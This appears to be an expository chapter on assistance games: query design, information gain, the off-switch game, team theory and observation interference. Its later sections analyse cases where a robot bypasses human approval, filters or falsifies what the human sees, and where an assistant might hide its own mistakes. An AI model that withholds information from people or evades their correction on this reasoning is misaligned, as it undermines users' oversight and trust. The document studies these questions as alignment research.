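The robot doesn't need to ask for θ itself. In *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh consider a robot that asks its operator to choose the best of k options. They show that the robot loses nothing by offering only policies (plans it might carry out). In the paperclip game, the answer to "Which of these three batches do you want?" is worth 17.78, as much as learning θ exactly. If the robot offers only the two specialised batches, the answer is worth 17.50.

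A question is also only useful if the person can answer it reliably. Suppose the robot asks the human to choose between 90 paperclips and 90 staples, or between 51 paperclips with 49 staples and 49 paperclips with 51 staples. A perfectly rational person's answer to either question would reveal whether θ is above 1/2. But a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 0.1 and θ = 0.75 picks the better option 99% of the time in the first case and only about 52% of the time in the second.

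*Information gain*, the average reduction in the robot's uncertainty about θ, takes this into account. If H measures uncertainty in bits, the information gain from an answer y is

$$\mathrm{IG}=H(y)-E_\theta\left[H(y\mid\theta)\right].$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what she will say, and the second is how unpredictable her answer would be even to someone who knew θ. Both questions about batches have a first term of 1 bit. For the second question, the second term is also almost 1 bit, so the robot would learn almost nothing about θ from her answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) uses information gain this way to choose questions that are informative for the robot and easy for the person. In simulations and a user study, the method learned people's rewards faster.

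People may infer from a robot's question that it knows less than it does. *Here's What I've Learned* gives the example of a robot that knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. To find out, it shows the person movements at different heights, some of which put the dishes in the wrong place. The person concludes that it still doesn't know where the dishes go. She may then explain something it already knows, so a more informative question can take more of her time.

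The robot also has to work out what her demonstrations omitted. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu point out that people may neglect an aspect of a task because they have too much to think about or because it is physically hard to demonstrate. A robot that treats every demonstration as complete may conclude that this aspect doesn't matter. Their framework detects such gaps so that the robot can seek explanations that target them.

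Spoken instructions leave gaps too. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, note that a robot told "I want oatmeal for breakfast" doesn't know whether to use milk or water, or which toppings to prepare. It could ask about each, but then the person would have to do more of the work. A language-model assistant faces the same choice when a request is ambiguous. Suppose it is 80% sure what the user means, and a wrong guess would waste ten minutes of her time. An answer then saves two minutes on average, so a question that takes one minute is worth asking. If she could spot and correct the mistake in thirty seconds, guessing would be better.

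### Making her reaction revealing

A robot can also learn by changing the situation and watching how the human responds. A self-driving car might edge toward the next lane to see whether the driver there makes room. In 2016, Sadigh and colleagues applied this idea to autonomous driving, using a robot that planned its actions to maximise the information it expected to gain about a person's internal state.

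Information gain measures how much the robot learns, whether or not it can use what it learns. Suppose one action by the robot would make the human reveal which half of the range θ lies in, and a second action would make her reveal which third. The information gain is 1 bit for the half and about 1.58 bits for the third, so a robot that maximises information gain chooses the second action. But for the original robot, knowing the half is worth more (17.50) than knowing the third (16.67).

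The two measures can disagree much more than this. Learning only the third decimal digit of θ would give the robot 3.32 bits of information. The mean of its belief would stay between 0.495 and 0.505, so the robot would make the mixed batch whatever the digit was, and the information would have no value. Information gain is still a reasonable guide when the robot doesn't yet know what decisions it will face. It is also often easier to compute, because the robot doesn't have to work out the best plan for every belief it might reach.

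How much a robot can learn by provoking reactions depends on how far it can change the human's situation. In the maze game of Kleine Büning and colleagues, the robot decides which doors to unlock, so it effectively designs the maze the human walks through. They prove that if the robot could create any pattern of possible moves for the human, then for every reward function there would be a policy under which her best response fits only that reward function, apart from changes of scale or added constants, which don't affect what anyone should do. Since the policy depends on the reward function, the robot can use this result to test a guess in a single episode, but not to discover the reward function in one step.

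Their algorithm doesn't require this much control. After each episode, the robot finds the reward functions that fit all of the human's responses so far, picks one at random, and follows the policy that would be best if it were correct. The robot never calculates the value of information, but it learns because a new guess can put the human in a new maze. In a simulated maze of 7 × 7 cells, where the robot could open two of the four doors at a time, this soon led to much less regret than observing her response to a single maze. When the simulated human made mistakes, seeing more paths through the same maze also helped, but seeing paths through new mazes helped much more.

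### A test in the kitchen

Ghose and colleagues tried to provoke revealing actions without delaying the task. They call a state a *critical decision point* if people with different goals would do different things next. Suppose the human may want a salad or a stew, which share most of their ingredients. If the robot adds something to the bowl or the pan, it commits to a dish that may be wrong. If it fetches the remaining shared ingredients instead, her next useful step is to put something in the bowl or the pan, which reveals the dish she wants. This adds no work, because someone had to fetch those ingredients anyway.

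The robot chooses its next step by looking four moves ahead and scoring each possible future on whether its own actions would suit many recipes and whether the human's actions would change its belief about the recipe. The researchers chose weights of 1 and 10 for these criteria by experiment. A robot that maximised expected reward wouldn't need such weights, because it would measure progress and the benefit of information in the same units.

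In simulation, the pair prepared 30 recipes, taking turns, with an average of 18.7 necessary steps. The table shows how many unnecessary steps they took with each method:

| Method | Extra steps |
| --- | --- |
| critical decision points, using the history of the task | 0.70 |
| maximum information gain, adapted from Sadigh and colleagues | 7.02 |
| critical decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
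| Bayesian Delegation, which helps with the most probable recipe | 11.0 |

The robot that used the history usually made its first correct guess of the recipe within the first third of the task, and it stopped making wrong guesses around the middle. It did worse when it used only one of the two criteria. With only the first criterion, it kept choosing generic steps and put off the specific ones the recipe needed.

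In a trial with a physical robot, the human wanted a kale and tomato smoothie. The robot that maximised information gain fetched an onion, which doesn't go into any of the smoothies, and the pair took seven extra steps. When the robot used critical decision points and the history instead, they took one extra step. In a second trial, with a parfait, the pair took eight extra steps with the first method and three with the second.

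These results give little evidence of how the method would work with ordinary users. The simulated humans followed correct recipes without mistakes, and one of the researchers played the human in both physical trials. The rules also didn't let either player wait. In Malik and colleagues' cooking game, waiting was the human's best way to signal that she wanted a sandwich. With this method, the robot uses up the steps that suit many recipes, which leaves the human mostly with steps that reveal which recipe she wants. If she could wait, she might not take any of those steps, and the robot would need to know what her waiting meant.

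The method also works against someone who doesn't want to reveal her goal. Ghose and colleagues had a robot play hide-and-seek with a second robot, which a researcher steered by remote control. The seeker approached until the hider fled, then moved out of sight to watch which way the hider went at a critical decision point. The seeker caught the hider in 27 steps on average, compared with 51 when it only tried to get closer and 66 when it explored at random. The hider does worse the better the seeker understands it, whereas the human in an assistance game benefits from whatever the robot learns, so she has a reason to make its probing unnecessary.

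### Leaving the decision to her

Sometimes the robot has a plan and only needs to know whether to go ahead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the choice described earlier between acting at once and waiting for the human's approval. The action is worth U to the human, and switching the robot off, which either player can do, is worth 0. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

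If the robot decides alone, it acts when the mean of U is positive and switches itself off when the mean is negative, so it earns max(E[U], 0). If it waits, a rational human lets it act when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. It then earns max(U, 0) whatever U is, for an average of E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from waiting is therefore

$$\Delta=E\left[\max(U,0)\right]-\max\left(E[U],0\right).$$

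This is the value of information from the first section, with her decision as the signal, so it can't be negative.

Suppose U is 3 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, because the human switches the robot off when U is −2, so the gain is 0.8. The gain depends on her decision reflecting U. If lightning switched the robot off half of the time, whatever U was, waiting would be worth only 0.5, and the robot would do better to act at once.

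The gain shrinks as the robot becomes certain, because she becomes less likely to change its decision. The table also shows how often she can make the wrong choice before the robot does better to decide alone:

| Probability that U = 3 | Gain from waiting | Highest acceptable error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 1.20 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 7% |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |

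The gain is largest at 0.4, where the mean of U is 0 and the robot has no reason of its own to prefer either acting or switching off. At 0.99, the robot should bypass a human who makes the wrong choice one time in a hundred. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler isn't a good judge of its driving.

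Another case is a human who makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. These mistakes do less harm than one would expect from the table, but the robot's reason to wait still depends on its uncertainty and her reliability. An overconfident robot will undervalue her judgment in the cases where the robot most needs correcting.

Waiting is also worthwhile only if interrupting the human carries little or no penalty. If the penalty is 0.1 per interruption, the robot should wait when the probability that U = 3 is 0.9 but act at once when it is 0.99. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the main results of the off-switch game depend on feedback carrying no penalty.

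### When each of them knows something different

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption and find that the robot should sometimes act without waiting for the human, even if she is perfectly rational.

In their example, the human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and only the robot knows whether its code is for the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely. The payoff is 0 if the robot doesn't run the code, and otherwise:

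| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always waits, the human learns nothing about the code. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The average payoff is 1.

The pair does better if the robot runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other combination of policies does as well. When the robot always waits, the human refuses legacy code on version 1.0, where it would earn 3, and agrees to it on version 2.0, where it loses 1. She chooses rationally, but makes both mistakes because she doesn't know what she is being asked to approve.

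In the optimal pair, she can also infer from the robot's waiting that the code is modern, though she would make the same choices without this inference. The pair does better if the robot can tell her which kind of code it has. The robot can then wait every time, she makes the right choice in all four cases, and the average payoff rises to 2. Being able to send this message is worth 0.25 to the optimal pair and 1 to a pair whose robot always waits.

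Garber and colleagues prove that if the robot's observations add nothing to the human's, or if the robot can tell her everything it has observed, then there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot always waits. If her observations add nothing to the robot's, it never needs to wait. A better-informed human doesn't always lead the robot to wait more often.

They show this with a version of the example that has three operating systems and two types of code:

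| | Type A | Type B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the robot should always wait. She agrees to run the code on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, the robot should run type A at once and wait only with type B. She then refuses only on version 1.0, which avoids the one case that loses 5, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. The robot has to run type A without asking because she can't tell the two types apart and would refuse both on version 1.0.

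More communication can also make the robot wait less often. Extra messages can't lower the payoff of the optimal pair, but unless the robot can report everything it has observed, one more message may make a different plan optimal. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the robot always waits, but almost never does once a single message is added.

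## When more information helps the pair, and why a helpful robot may still withhold some

In the games Garber and colleagues study, an extra message never lowers the best payoff the pair can reach, because the human and the robot earn the same reward. Players with competing interests have no such guarantee, and more information can leave all of them worse off.

### How information can hurt

Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003) give an example with a playing card in *Positive value of information in games*. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021) retell it in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*. The card is equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 guesses its colour aloud, and then Player 2 guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2, whether or not they are right. If they name different colours, the player who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

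If neither has seen the card, Player 2 does best to name the colour that Player 1 didn't, and each wins $3 on average. If both have seen it, Player 1 names the true colour, because a wrong guess would hand Player 2 the $6. Player 2 then names it as well, and each gets $2. The same reasoning gives the results when only one player sees the card and both know who it is:

| Who sees the card | Player 1 wins | Player 2 wins |
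| --- | --- | --- |
| neither | $3 | $3 |
| only Player 1 | $2 | $2 |
| only Player 2 | $1 | $4 |
| both | $2 | $2 |

When only Player 1 knows the colour, Player 2 treats Player 1's guess as a tip and copies it, so Player 1's knowledge costs each of them a dollar. Ignoring the card doesn't help Player 1. If both players have seen it and Player 1 guesses at random, Player 2 still uses what she knows, and Player 1's average falls to $1.

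Together they win $6 when they name different colours and $4 when they name the same one. If they pooled their winnings, they would always name different colours, whether or not they had seen the card, so the information would neither help nor harm them.

Information can also stop people from insuring each other. The classic source is *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (Hirshleifer, 1971). Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2003) summarise its result as showing that better public information can make people who share risks worse off, judged before the news arrives. Suppose one of two farmers will lose her crop, each with probability 1/2, and the other will harvest 100. Each values an income at its square root. If they agree to split the harvest, each gets 50, which is worth 7.07. If a reliable forecast shows who will lose her crop before they agree,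 the lucky farmer won't share. Before the forecast, each then has an even chance of 100 or nothing, which is worth 5 on average.

*On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) uses the term "maven" for someone outside the game who holds the information. It measures the maven's power by the set of outcomes he can make the only equilibrium by passing information on. In the card game, the players would together pay a maven who had seen the card up to $2 to keep quiet.

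In these examples the loss comes from the news itself, but a player can also lose because others know that she will be informed. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) describes two manufacturers who choose how much of the same product to make. Suppose production is free and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each makes 4 and earns 16. If the second can see what the first has made, the first makes 6, the second's best response is to make 3, and they earn 18 and 9. The second manufacturer would like to commit to ignoring what she sees, but once the first has made 6, ignoring it would lower her profit.

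If she had looked in secret, the first manufacturer would still have made 4, and she would still have earned 16. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects to the usual comparison between two separate games because it changes what the other players know as well as what the player knows. When he embeds both situations in one larger game, the better-informed player is no worse off.

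The effect of better information also depends on how far the players' interests conflict. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault (2021), in *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures*, note that a player always does at least as well when her own information improves or her opponent's gets worse. Basar and Ho (1974) compared two games that are not zero-sum. In one, with quadratic costs and normal noise, better information for either player lowered the costs of both. In the other, a market with two sellers, better information raised the profit of the seller who had it and lowered the rival's.

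### Why the best joint payoff cannot fall

Marschak and Radner's theory of teams covers players who share one payoff but have different information. A team's best achievable payoff can't fall when its signals become more informative, because the players can simulate the noisier signals and act as they would have with those.

Let w stand for everything that affects the reward and that some player may not know, including the human's goal. Under the better signals S, the human sees s_H and the robot sees s_R before they act. Under the noisier signals T, they see t_H and t_R. Suppose each player could produce the noisy signal from the better one without knowing anything else:

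$$P(t_H,t_R\mid w)=\sum_{s_H,s_R}Q_H(t_H\mid s_H)\,Q_R(t_R\mid s_R)\,P(s_H,s_R\mid w).$$

Now take the policy pair that is best under T. When the players have S, the human can draw a t_H at random from Q_H after seeing s_H and do what her old policy prescribes for it, and the robot can do the same with Q_R. Every combination of w and the two actions is then exactly as likely as before, so the pair earns the same reward. It follows that

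$$\max_{\pi_H,\pi_R}J_S(\pi_H,\pi_R)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi_H,\pi_R}J_T(\pi_H,\pi_R).$$

The condition can fail even when each player becomes better informed. Suppose a switch is up or down with equal probability, and the pair earns 1 only if both players guess its position. If they both see the same reading, which is right 80% of the time, they follow it and earn 0.8 on average. If instead each has a separate reading that is right 85% of the time, they are both right only 0.85², or about 72%, of the time. The pair does worse, although each player has a more accurate reading, because their mistakes no longer coincide. Adding noise to the separate readings can't reproduce the shared one, so the theorem doesn't apply.

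The proof compares only optimal pairs, so it guarantees nothing about other equilibria. Bassan and colleagues prove a result that covers more than team problems. It applies to games in which, under the finer information, one combination of payoffs is at least as good for every player as any other feasible combination. Games with a shared reward always have such a combination. Some equilibrium gives the players these payoffs, and every player does at least as well in it as in any equilibrium under coarser information. Conversely, if a set of feasible payoffs has no such combination, there is a game with those payoffs in which some player prefers an equilibrium under coarser information to every equilibrium under finer information. The card game is an example, since none of its outcomes is best for both players.

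This result concerns the best equilibrium under the finer information, and a bad equilibrium may still get worse. Suppose the human and the robot are moving a load that is equally likely to be heavy or light, and each chooses a short or long route without seeing the other's choice.

| Routes chosen | Heavy load | Light load | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| both short | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| one short, one long | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
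| both long | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If neither player knows the weight, the short route is better for each whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is worth 4. If both know it, there can be an equilibrium in which they take the short route when the load is light and the long route when it is heavy. Neither would switch alone when the load is heavy, because that would lower the reward from 1 to 0. This equilibrium is worth 2.5 on average. The best equilibrium is still worth 4, as the theorem requires.

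Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, also compare only the highest payoffs. They characterise exactly when one set of signals is better than another for a team, for each of four kinds of solution. The first is the ordinary (Nash) equilibrium. The next two are forms of correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator recommends actions that nobody gains by disobeying. In the fourth, the recommendations tell no player anything new about the state. The conditions differ between solutions because signals also help players coordinate, as in the switch example, and a mediator can supply some of that coordination instead.

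*Comparison of Oracles* (Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang, 2025) compares sources that inform all the players publicly. It ranks one source above another if the first can match the second's whole set of equilibrium outcomes in every game.

### When the robot can affect what the human sees

Bassan and colleagues and Lehrer and colleagues study games in which everyone acts once, at the same time. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies longer games in which the players' actions also affect what each player sees. It extends the assistance game so that after each step, the human and the robot receive private observations, o_H and o_R, with probabilities that depend on the new state and on both actions. The human still knows θ but may no longer know the state of the world.

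The robot can then leave the human less informed than it could have. Emmons and colleagues call a robot action â *observation-interfering* if some other action a has the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but, whatever the human does, gives her a more informative signal in Blackwell's sense. A policy *interferes at the action level* if it ever takes such an action. Because the two actions must have the same effects, the definition excludes ordinary trade-offs. For example, a robot that blocks a camera while repairing a roof isn't interfering if it can do the repair only from that spot.

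The definition ignores what the human already knows. If she saw her computer's version of Linux a minute ago, hiding it now may count as interference, although she loses nothing. Conversely, if the robot can't show her both the Linux version she already knows and a useful new signal, showing only the version doesn't count as interference, because neither signal contains the other. Emmons and colleagues consider these flaws minor because none of their examples depends on them.

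In the main example, the human wants to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips, and asks her computer which of ten versions are available. Only some are available, and only some of those are compatible with her other software. She will see a list of the available versions, while the robot sees which versions are compatible. Before the list appears, the robot can remove any versions from it. She then picks one, and the pair earns 1 if that version is both available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

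The robot has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible actions, and all but one interfere, because the human sees the complete list only if the robot removes nothing. The best policy is still to remove every incompatible version. Every version left on the list will work, so the human can pick any of them and the pair always earns 1.

In the formal game, at least one version always works, and every combination of available and compatible versions that satisfies this is equally likely. If the robot never removed anything, the human would have to pick blindly among the available versions and would succeed only about 53% of the time. A robot that never interferes has to take the same action whatever it knows, so it can't pass on any of its knowledge. This is why every optimal pair in this game involves interference at the action level.

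The human doesn't need to decode anything. Emmons and colleagues say that she *observes naively* if her policy would be a best response to some robot that never interferes. She picks a version from the list just as she would if she believed the list was complete.

### Why a whole policy never needs to interfere

This example doesn't conflict with the team theorem, even though the complete list seems more informative than any shortened one. The robot uses its own knowledge to filter the list, so the filtered list isn't just the complete one with noise added. The human couldn't produce it from the complete list, because she doesn't know which versions are incompatible. If the robot always removed the same versions, such as 3 and 7, she could produce the shorter list by crossing them off herself.

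Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition, which compares rules for choosing actions instead of single actions. At each step, the robot's policy gives a rule that assigns an action to everything the robot may have observed. The policy *interferes at the policy level* if, at some step, another rule would have the same effect on the state and the reward but make the human's next observation more informative about the state, assuming she knows which rule the robot follows.

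The filtering rule passes this test. When the human knows the rule, the filtered list shows her which versions are both available and compatible, but not whether a missing version is unavailable or incompatible. The complete list shows which versions are available but not which are compatible, so neither list is a noisy copy of the other.

A robot's choice of physical actions can also count as interference. Suppose the robot knows that a door is locked, and the human can see what the robot does. Trying the handle would show her that the door is locked without changing the door. Emmons and colleagues count not trying the handle as interference at the policy level.

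Every partially observable assistance game provably has an optimal pair of policies in which the robot doesn't interfere at the policy level. The proof begins with any optimal pair of policies. If a more informative rule with the same effects exists, the robot adopts it, and the human adds noise to her observations until they have the same distribution as before. Her actions and the pair's reward are then unchanged.

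This replacement might go on forever, because there are infinitely many randomised rules and each might have a more informative successor. To exclude this, Emmons and colleagues consider all the rules for a given step that belong to some optimal pair, and choose the one that leaves the human least uncertain about the state on average, as measured by entropy. Such a rule exists because the payoff and the uncertainty both change continuously with the rule. A more informative rule would also belong to an optimal pair, by the noise argument, and would leave her strictly less uncertain. That contradicts the choice, so no more informative rule exists.

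The resulting policy may still interfere at the level of individual actions. Suppose a thermometer shows a random number between −20 and 0 when it is cold and between 0 and 40 when it is warm. The robot has better evidence about the temperature and can overwrite the display with any number. If it always writes its own estimate and the human knows this, she learns more than she would from the thermometer. Yet each overwriting action, taken on its own, is interference, because she would learn nothing from a display that showed the same number whatever the temperature.

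### When the robot has no reason to hide anything

In the software example, the robot has to interfere because it knows something the human doesn't and can't tell her directly. Emmons and colleagues prove that the robot wouldn't need to interfere if it knew nothing she didn't, or if it could tell her directly.

If the robot has no private information, meaning that its observations are a function of the human's, then some optimal pair of policies involves no interference even at the action level. We can replace each interfering action with the more informative alternative and let the human add the noise herself. She knows everything the robot has seen, so she knows when and how it would have interfered.

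In another example, the robot tries to install CUDA on a remote machine where logging is switched off, and the installation succeeds half of the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running it would be worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and the pair earns 0. If the robot switches logging on first, she runs the experiment only after a successful installation, and the pair earns 0.5 on average. The optimal robot therefore switches logging on, which lets the human see when the installation has failed.

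Emmons and colleagues contrast this with a finding by Lang and colleagues that reinforcement learning from human feedback can reward an assistant for hiding error messages. An assistant trained to get good ratings gains when the rater doesn't notice a failure. In an assistance game, the robot earns the reward the human actually gets, so it would gain nothing by hiding a failure.

If the robot does have private information but can send the human unlimited messages without penalty, some optimal pair again has no interference at the action level. The robot tells her everything it has observed, and she can then reproduce whatever it would have done to her signals. In the software example, it would show her the complete list and tell her which versions are compatible. If both players share all their private information, planning also gets easier, because the decentralised problem becomes an ordinary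 POMDP.

Real messages take time to read, and the human may misunderstand them. In the software example, filtering already achieves the maximum of 1 without extra reading, so it would be better than a message that had even a small drawback. For this reason, Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter in practice, even for assistants that can write to their users.

### Disguising a choice to learn a preference

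A robot may also interfere to learn something from the human. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, the human chooses between two nodes (computers) in a cluster. Sometimes one node is built for graphics processors (GPUs) and the other for ordinary processors (CPUs). At other times both are CPU nodes, one Intel and one AMD. She cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and only a little about the brand. Later, the robot must choose a GPU node or a CPU node for her. The choice is worth 10 if it matches her preference and 0 otherwise.

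Suppose both nodes are CPU nodes and she gets 1 if she picks her favourite brand. If she simply picks it, the robot learns about the brand but not about the preference that matters later. The robot can change the display, however, so that one of the two appears to be a GPU node. Her choice will then show which kind she prefers. If all her possible preferences are equally likely, the averages are:

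| What happens | Her choice now | The robot's choice later | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| true display, she picks her favourite brand | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| false display, she picks the kind she prefers | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| true display, she uses her choice as a code | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| true display, and she tells the robot which kind she prefers | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The code in the third row might be "the node on the left means GPU". The players score as much with it as with the false display, so an optimal pair of policies without interference exists, as the theorem requires. But the players would need to agree on the code beforehand, and she would have to give up her favourite brand half the time to use it. Emmons and colleagues think people are unlikely to do this. They say she *acts naively* if she picks whatever is immediately best whenever her choice doesn't affect the state of the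 world.

If the human acts naively, the robot's best response in this game is to interfere at both the action level and the policy level. Letting the robot send her messages doesn't change this, because she has the information the robot lacks. When both can send messages for free, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which she observes and acts naively and the robot doesn't interfere at either level. The robot could learn her preference here by asking a single question, but Emmons and colleagues have in mind a robot that makes many decisions for her, and asking about each would be cumbersome.

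### Sparing an error-prone human a close choice

Someone who makes mistakes may choose better with less information, even if neither player knows anything that the other doesn't. Suppose the human has to run a command with one of two flags (options that change what the command does). The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The robot can show her the manual page, which lists the exact values, or a short summary, which identifies the better flag but not its value. After reading the summary, she values the better flag at its average, 4.

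A perfectly rational human would pick the better flag either way and earn 4. A Boltzmann-rational human makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. If the gap between them is g, she loses on average

$$\frac{g}{1+e^{\beta g}}.$$

At β = 1, she loses 0.27 with the manual when the gap is 1 and 0.006 when it is 7, which averages to about 0.14. With the summary, she always sees a gap of 4 and loses 0.07. So she earns about 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary.

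The advantage depends on how rational she is:

| β | With the manual page | With the summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.60 | 2.39 |
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 1.3 | 3.89 | 3.98 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 4.00 |

The manual is better when β is below about 0.77. Such a human makes many mistakes even with the summary, so it helps her to know when the stakes are high. Emmons and colleagues prove that, for any single decision, extra information does no harm when β is close enough to 0. When β is large enough, withholding information is better if it concerns only how much better the best option is, and never which option is best. The gain from withholding shrinks toward zero as β grows, since she hardly makes mistakes anyway.

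Only the product of β and the rewards matters, so for any β we can rescale the rewards until the summary is better. So for every degree of Boltzmann rationality, there is a game in which the robot has to interfere at both levels to do its best. This is consistent with the earlier theorems, which assume that the human can treat a detailed signal as though it were a vague one. A human could do that here by ignoring the sizes of the gaps, but a Boltzmann-rational human responds to them automatically.

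The effect in this example comes entirely from the size of the gaps. Emmons and colleagues explain it by saying that the manual page is complicated and easy to misinterpret, but their model doesn't include the page's length or difficulty. If long documents also confuse people, that would be another reason to show the summary.

### How much to hide

Hiding one thing to communicate another usually has a drawback, though it has none in the software example. Emmons and colleagues measure this trade-off with a simulated shopping game. Each of five products is worth H + R, where H and R are two qualities drawn at random between 0 and 1. The human sees only H. The robot sees R for some products and can hide products from her. She then chooses among the rest, favouring higher H with Boltzmann rationality β.

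If the robot has to hide a fixed number of products, it does best to hide those with the lowest R, counting R as 0.5 where it hasn't seen the value. This removes poor products but may also remove the one with the highest H. For a human who always picks the highest H she can see, and for one who picks at random, we can calculate the average payoffs exactly:

| Products hidden | Best visible H, robot knows no R | Best visible H, robot knows two | Best visible H, robot knows all five | Random pick, robot knows two |
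| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.333 | 1.333 | 1.333 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.300 | 1.352 | 1.383 | 1.052 |
| 2 | 1.250 | 1.333 | 1.417 | 1.083 |
| 3 | 1.167 | 1.292 | 1.417 | 1.125 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.208 | 1.333 | 1.208 |

The simulations show the same pattern, with 30,000 trials for each setting and values of β from 0.01 to 100. When the human chose almost at random, the robot did best by hiding four products, which made the choice for her, even though it knew R for only two. As she became more rational, hiding too many products wasted what she knew. The robot gained more from hiding products when it knew more, and when it had no private observations, each additional hidden product lowered the payoff.

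Filtering is still a crude way to communicate. If the robot knew all five values of R and could tell them to a rational human, she would earn 1.477 on average, compared with at most 1.417 from hiding a fixed number of products. The simulated human also learns nothing from seeing that a product is still on display. Suppose the robot knows R for two products and always hides two. If one of the products it has checked is still on display, its R must be above 0.5 and averages 0.75, compared with an average of 0.5 for a product the robot hasn't checked. A human who knew the policy would take this into account. No people took part in the experiment, so it doesn't show whether real shoppers would.

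### Whether filtering counts as deception

Emmons and colleagues chose the word "interference" over "deception" because a human who knows the robot's policy can keep calibrated beliefs, meaning that 70% of the things she gives a 70% chance turn out to be true. She does this by applying Bayes' rule, treating the robot's policy as part of the process that produces her observations. Interference may leave her less certain without making her systematically wrong.

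She can do this even if the robot changes its policy between games, as long as she knows the initial policy and the rule by which it changes. If she is unsure of the policy, a calibrated probability distribution over the possible policies is enough.

In the software example, a version missing from the filtered list is still available one time in three. A human who knows about the filtering will give it that probability. One who thinks the list is complete will be sure the version is unavailable, so she will be wrong about a third of the missing versions. She will still install something that works, and her mistake doesn't lower the reward in this game. It could cause harm outside the game, for example if she told a colleague with different software that the version he needed didn't exist.

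The false display of nodes is closer to lying in the ordinary sense, because the robot presents a CPU node as a GPU node. It can work even on a human who knows about it. Suppose half of the displays that offer a GPU node and a CPU node are false. If she prefers GPUs and picks the apparent GPU node, she gets 1 when the display is true and 0.5 on average when it is false. That averages 0.75, compared with 0.25 for picking the other node. So her choice still shows the robot which kind she prefers, and her beliefs are calibrated throughout. Anyone who objects to the false display therefore needs a reason other than calibration, such as that the robot showed the human something untrue without her consent.

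The calibration result also requires the human to know a lot about the robot. Few users of an AI assistant know its policy, and they can observe less and less of what it does. Emmons and colleagues point out that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can search the web and return only summaries. An assistant might leave out a page because it is irrelevant, or because it reports the assistant's own mistake, and the user would see the same summary in both cases. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they interfere with what users see and let users override the interference.

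The theorem about free messages offers one way to judge such cases. If the robot can label a version "incompatible" with a free message, the human gets both the complete list and the robot's knowledge, and a rational human can do at least as well as with the filtered list. The robot therefore doesn't need to remove the version to tell her that it is incompatible. If it removes the version anyway, it might be sparing her reading time or a choice she would probably get wrong, but it might also be pursuing a goal she doesn't share.

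## When the human does not play the part the equilibrium gives her

The human may not follow her half of an optimal policy pair. Even if she and the robot have exactly the same objective, she may not teach it as its policy assumes, perhaps because she is in a hurry or doesn't know that it learns from her. If her objective differs slightly from the one the robot maximises, she has a reason to mislead it.

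### How much her behaviour matters

Malik and colleagues simulated four kinds of human who share the robot's goal, in a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes. They trained one robot to expect each kind, then paired every human with every robot. The table shows how often each pair prepared the right recipe. "Noisy" means Boltzmann-rational.

| Human's actual behaviour | Robot expects pedagogic, rational | Robot expects pedagogic, noisy | Robot expects expert, rational | Robot expects expert, noisy | Average |
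| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pedagogic, rational | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 94% |
| pedagogic, noisy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% | 91% |
| expert, rational | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| expert, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% | 41% |

The human's behaviour affects the average far more than the robot's assumptions do. The average falls from 94% with the best human to 41% with the worst, while the best and worst robots differ by about 10 points. Noise lowers the pedagogic human's average by 3 points and the expert's by 29.

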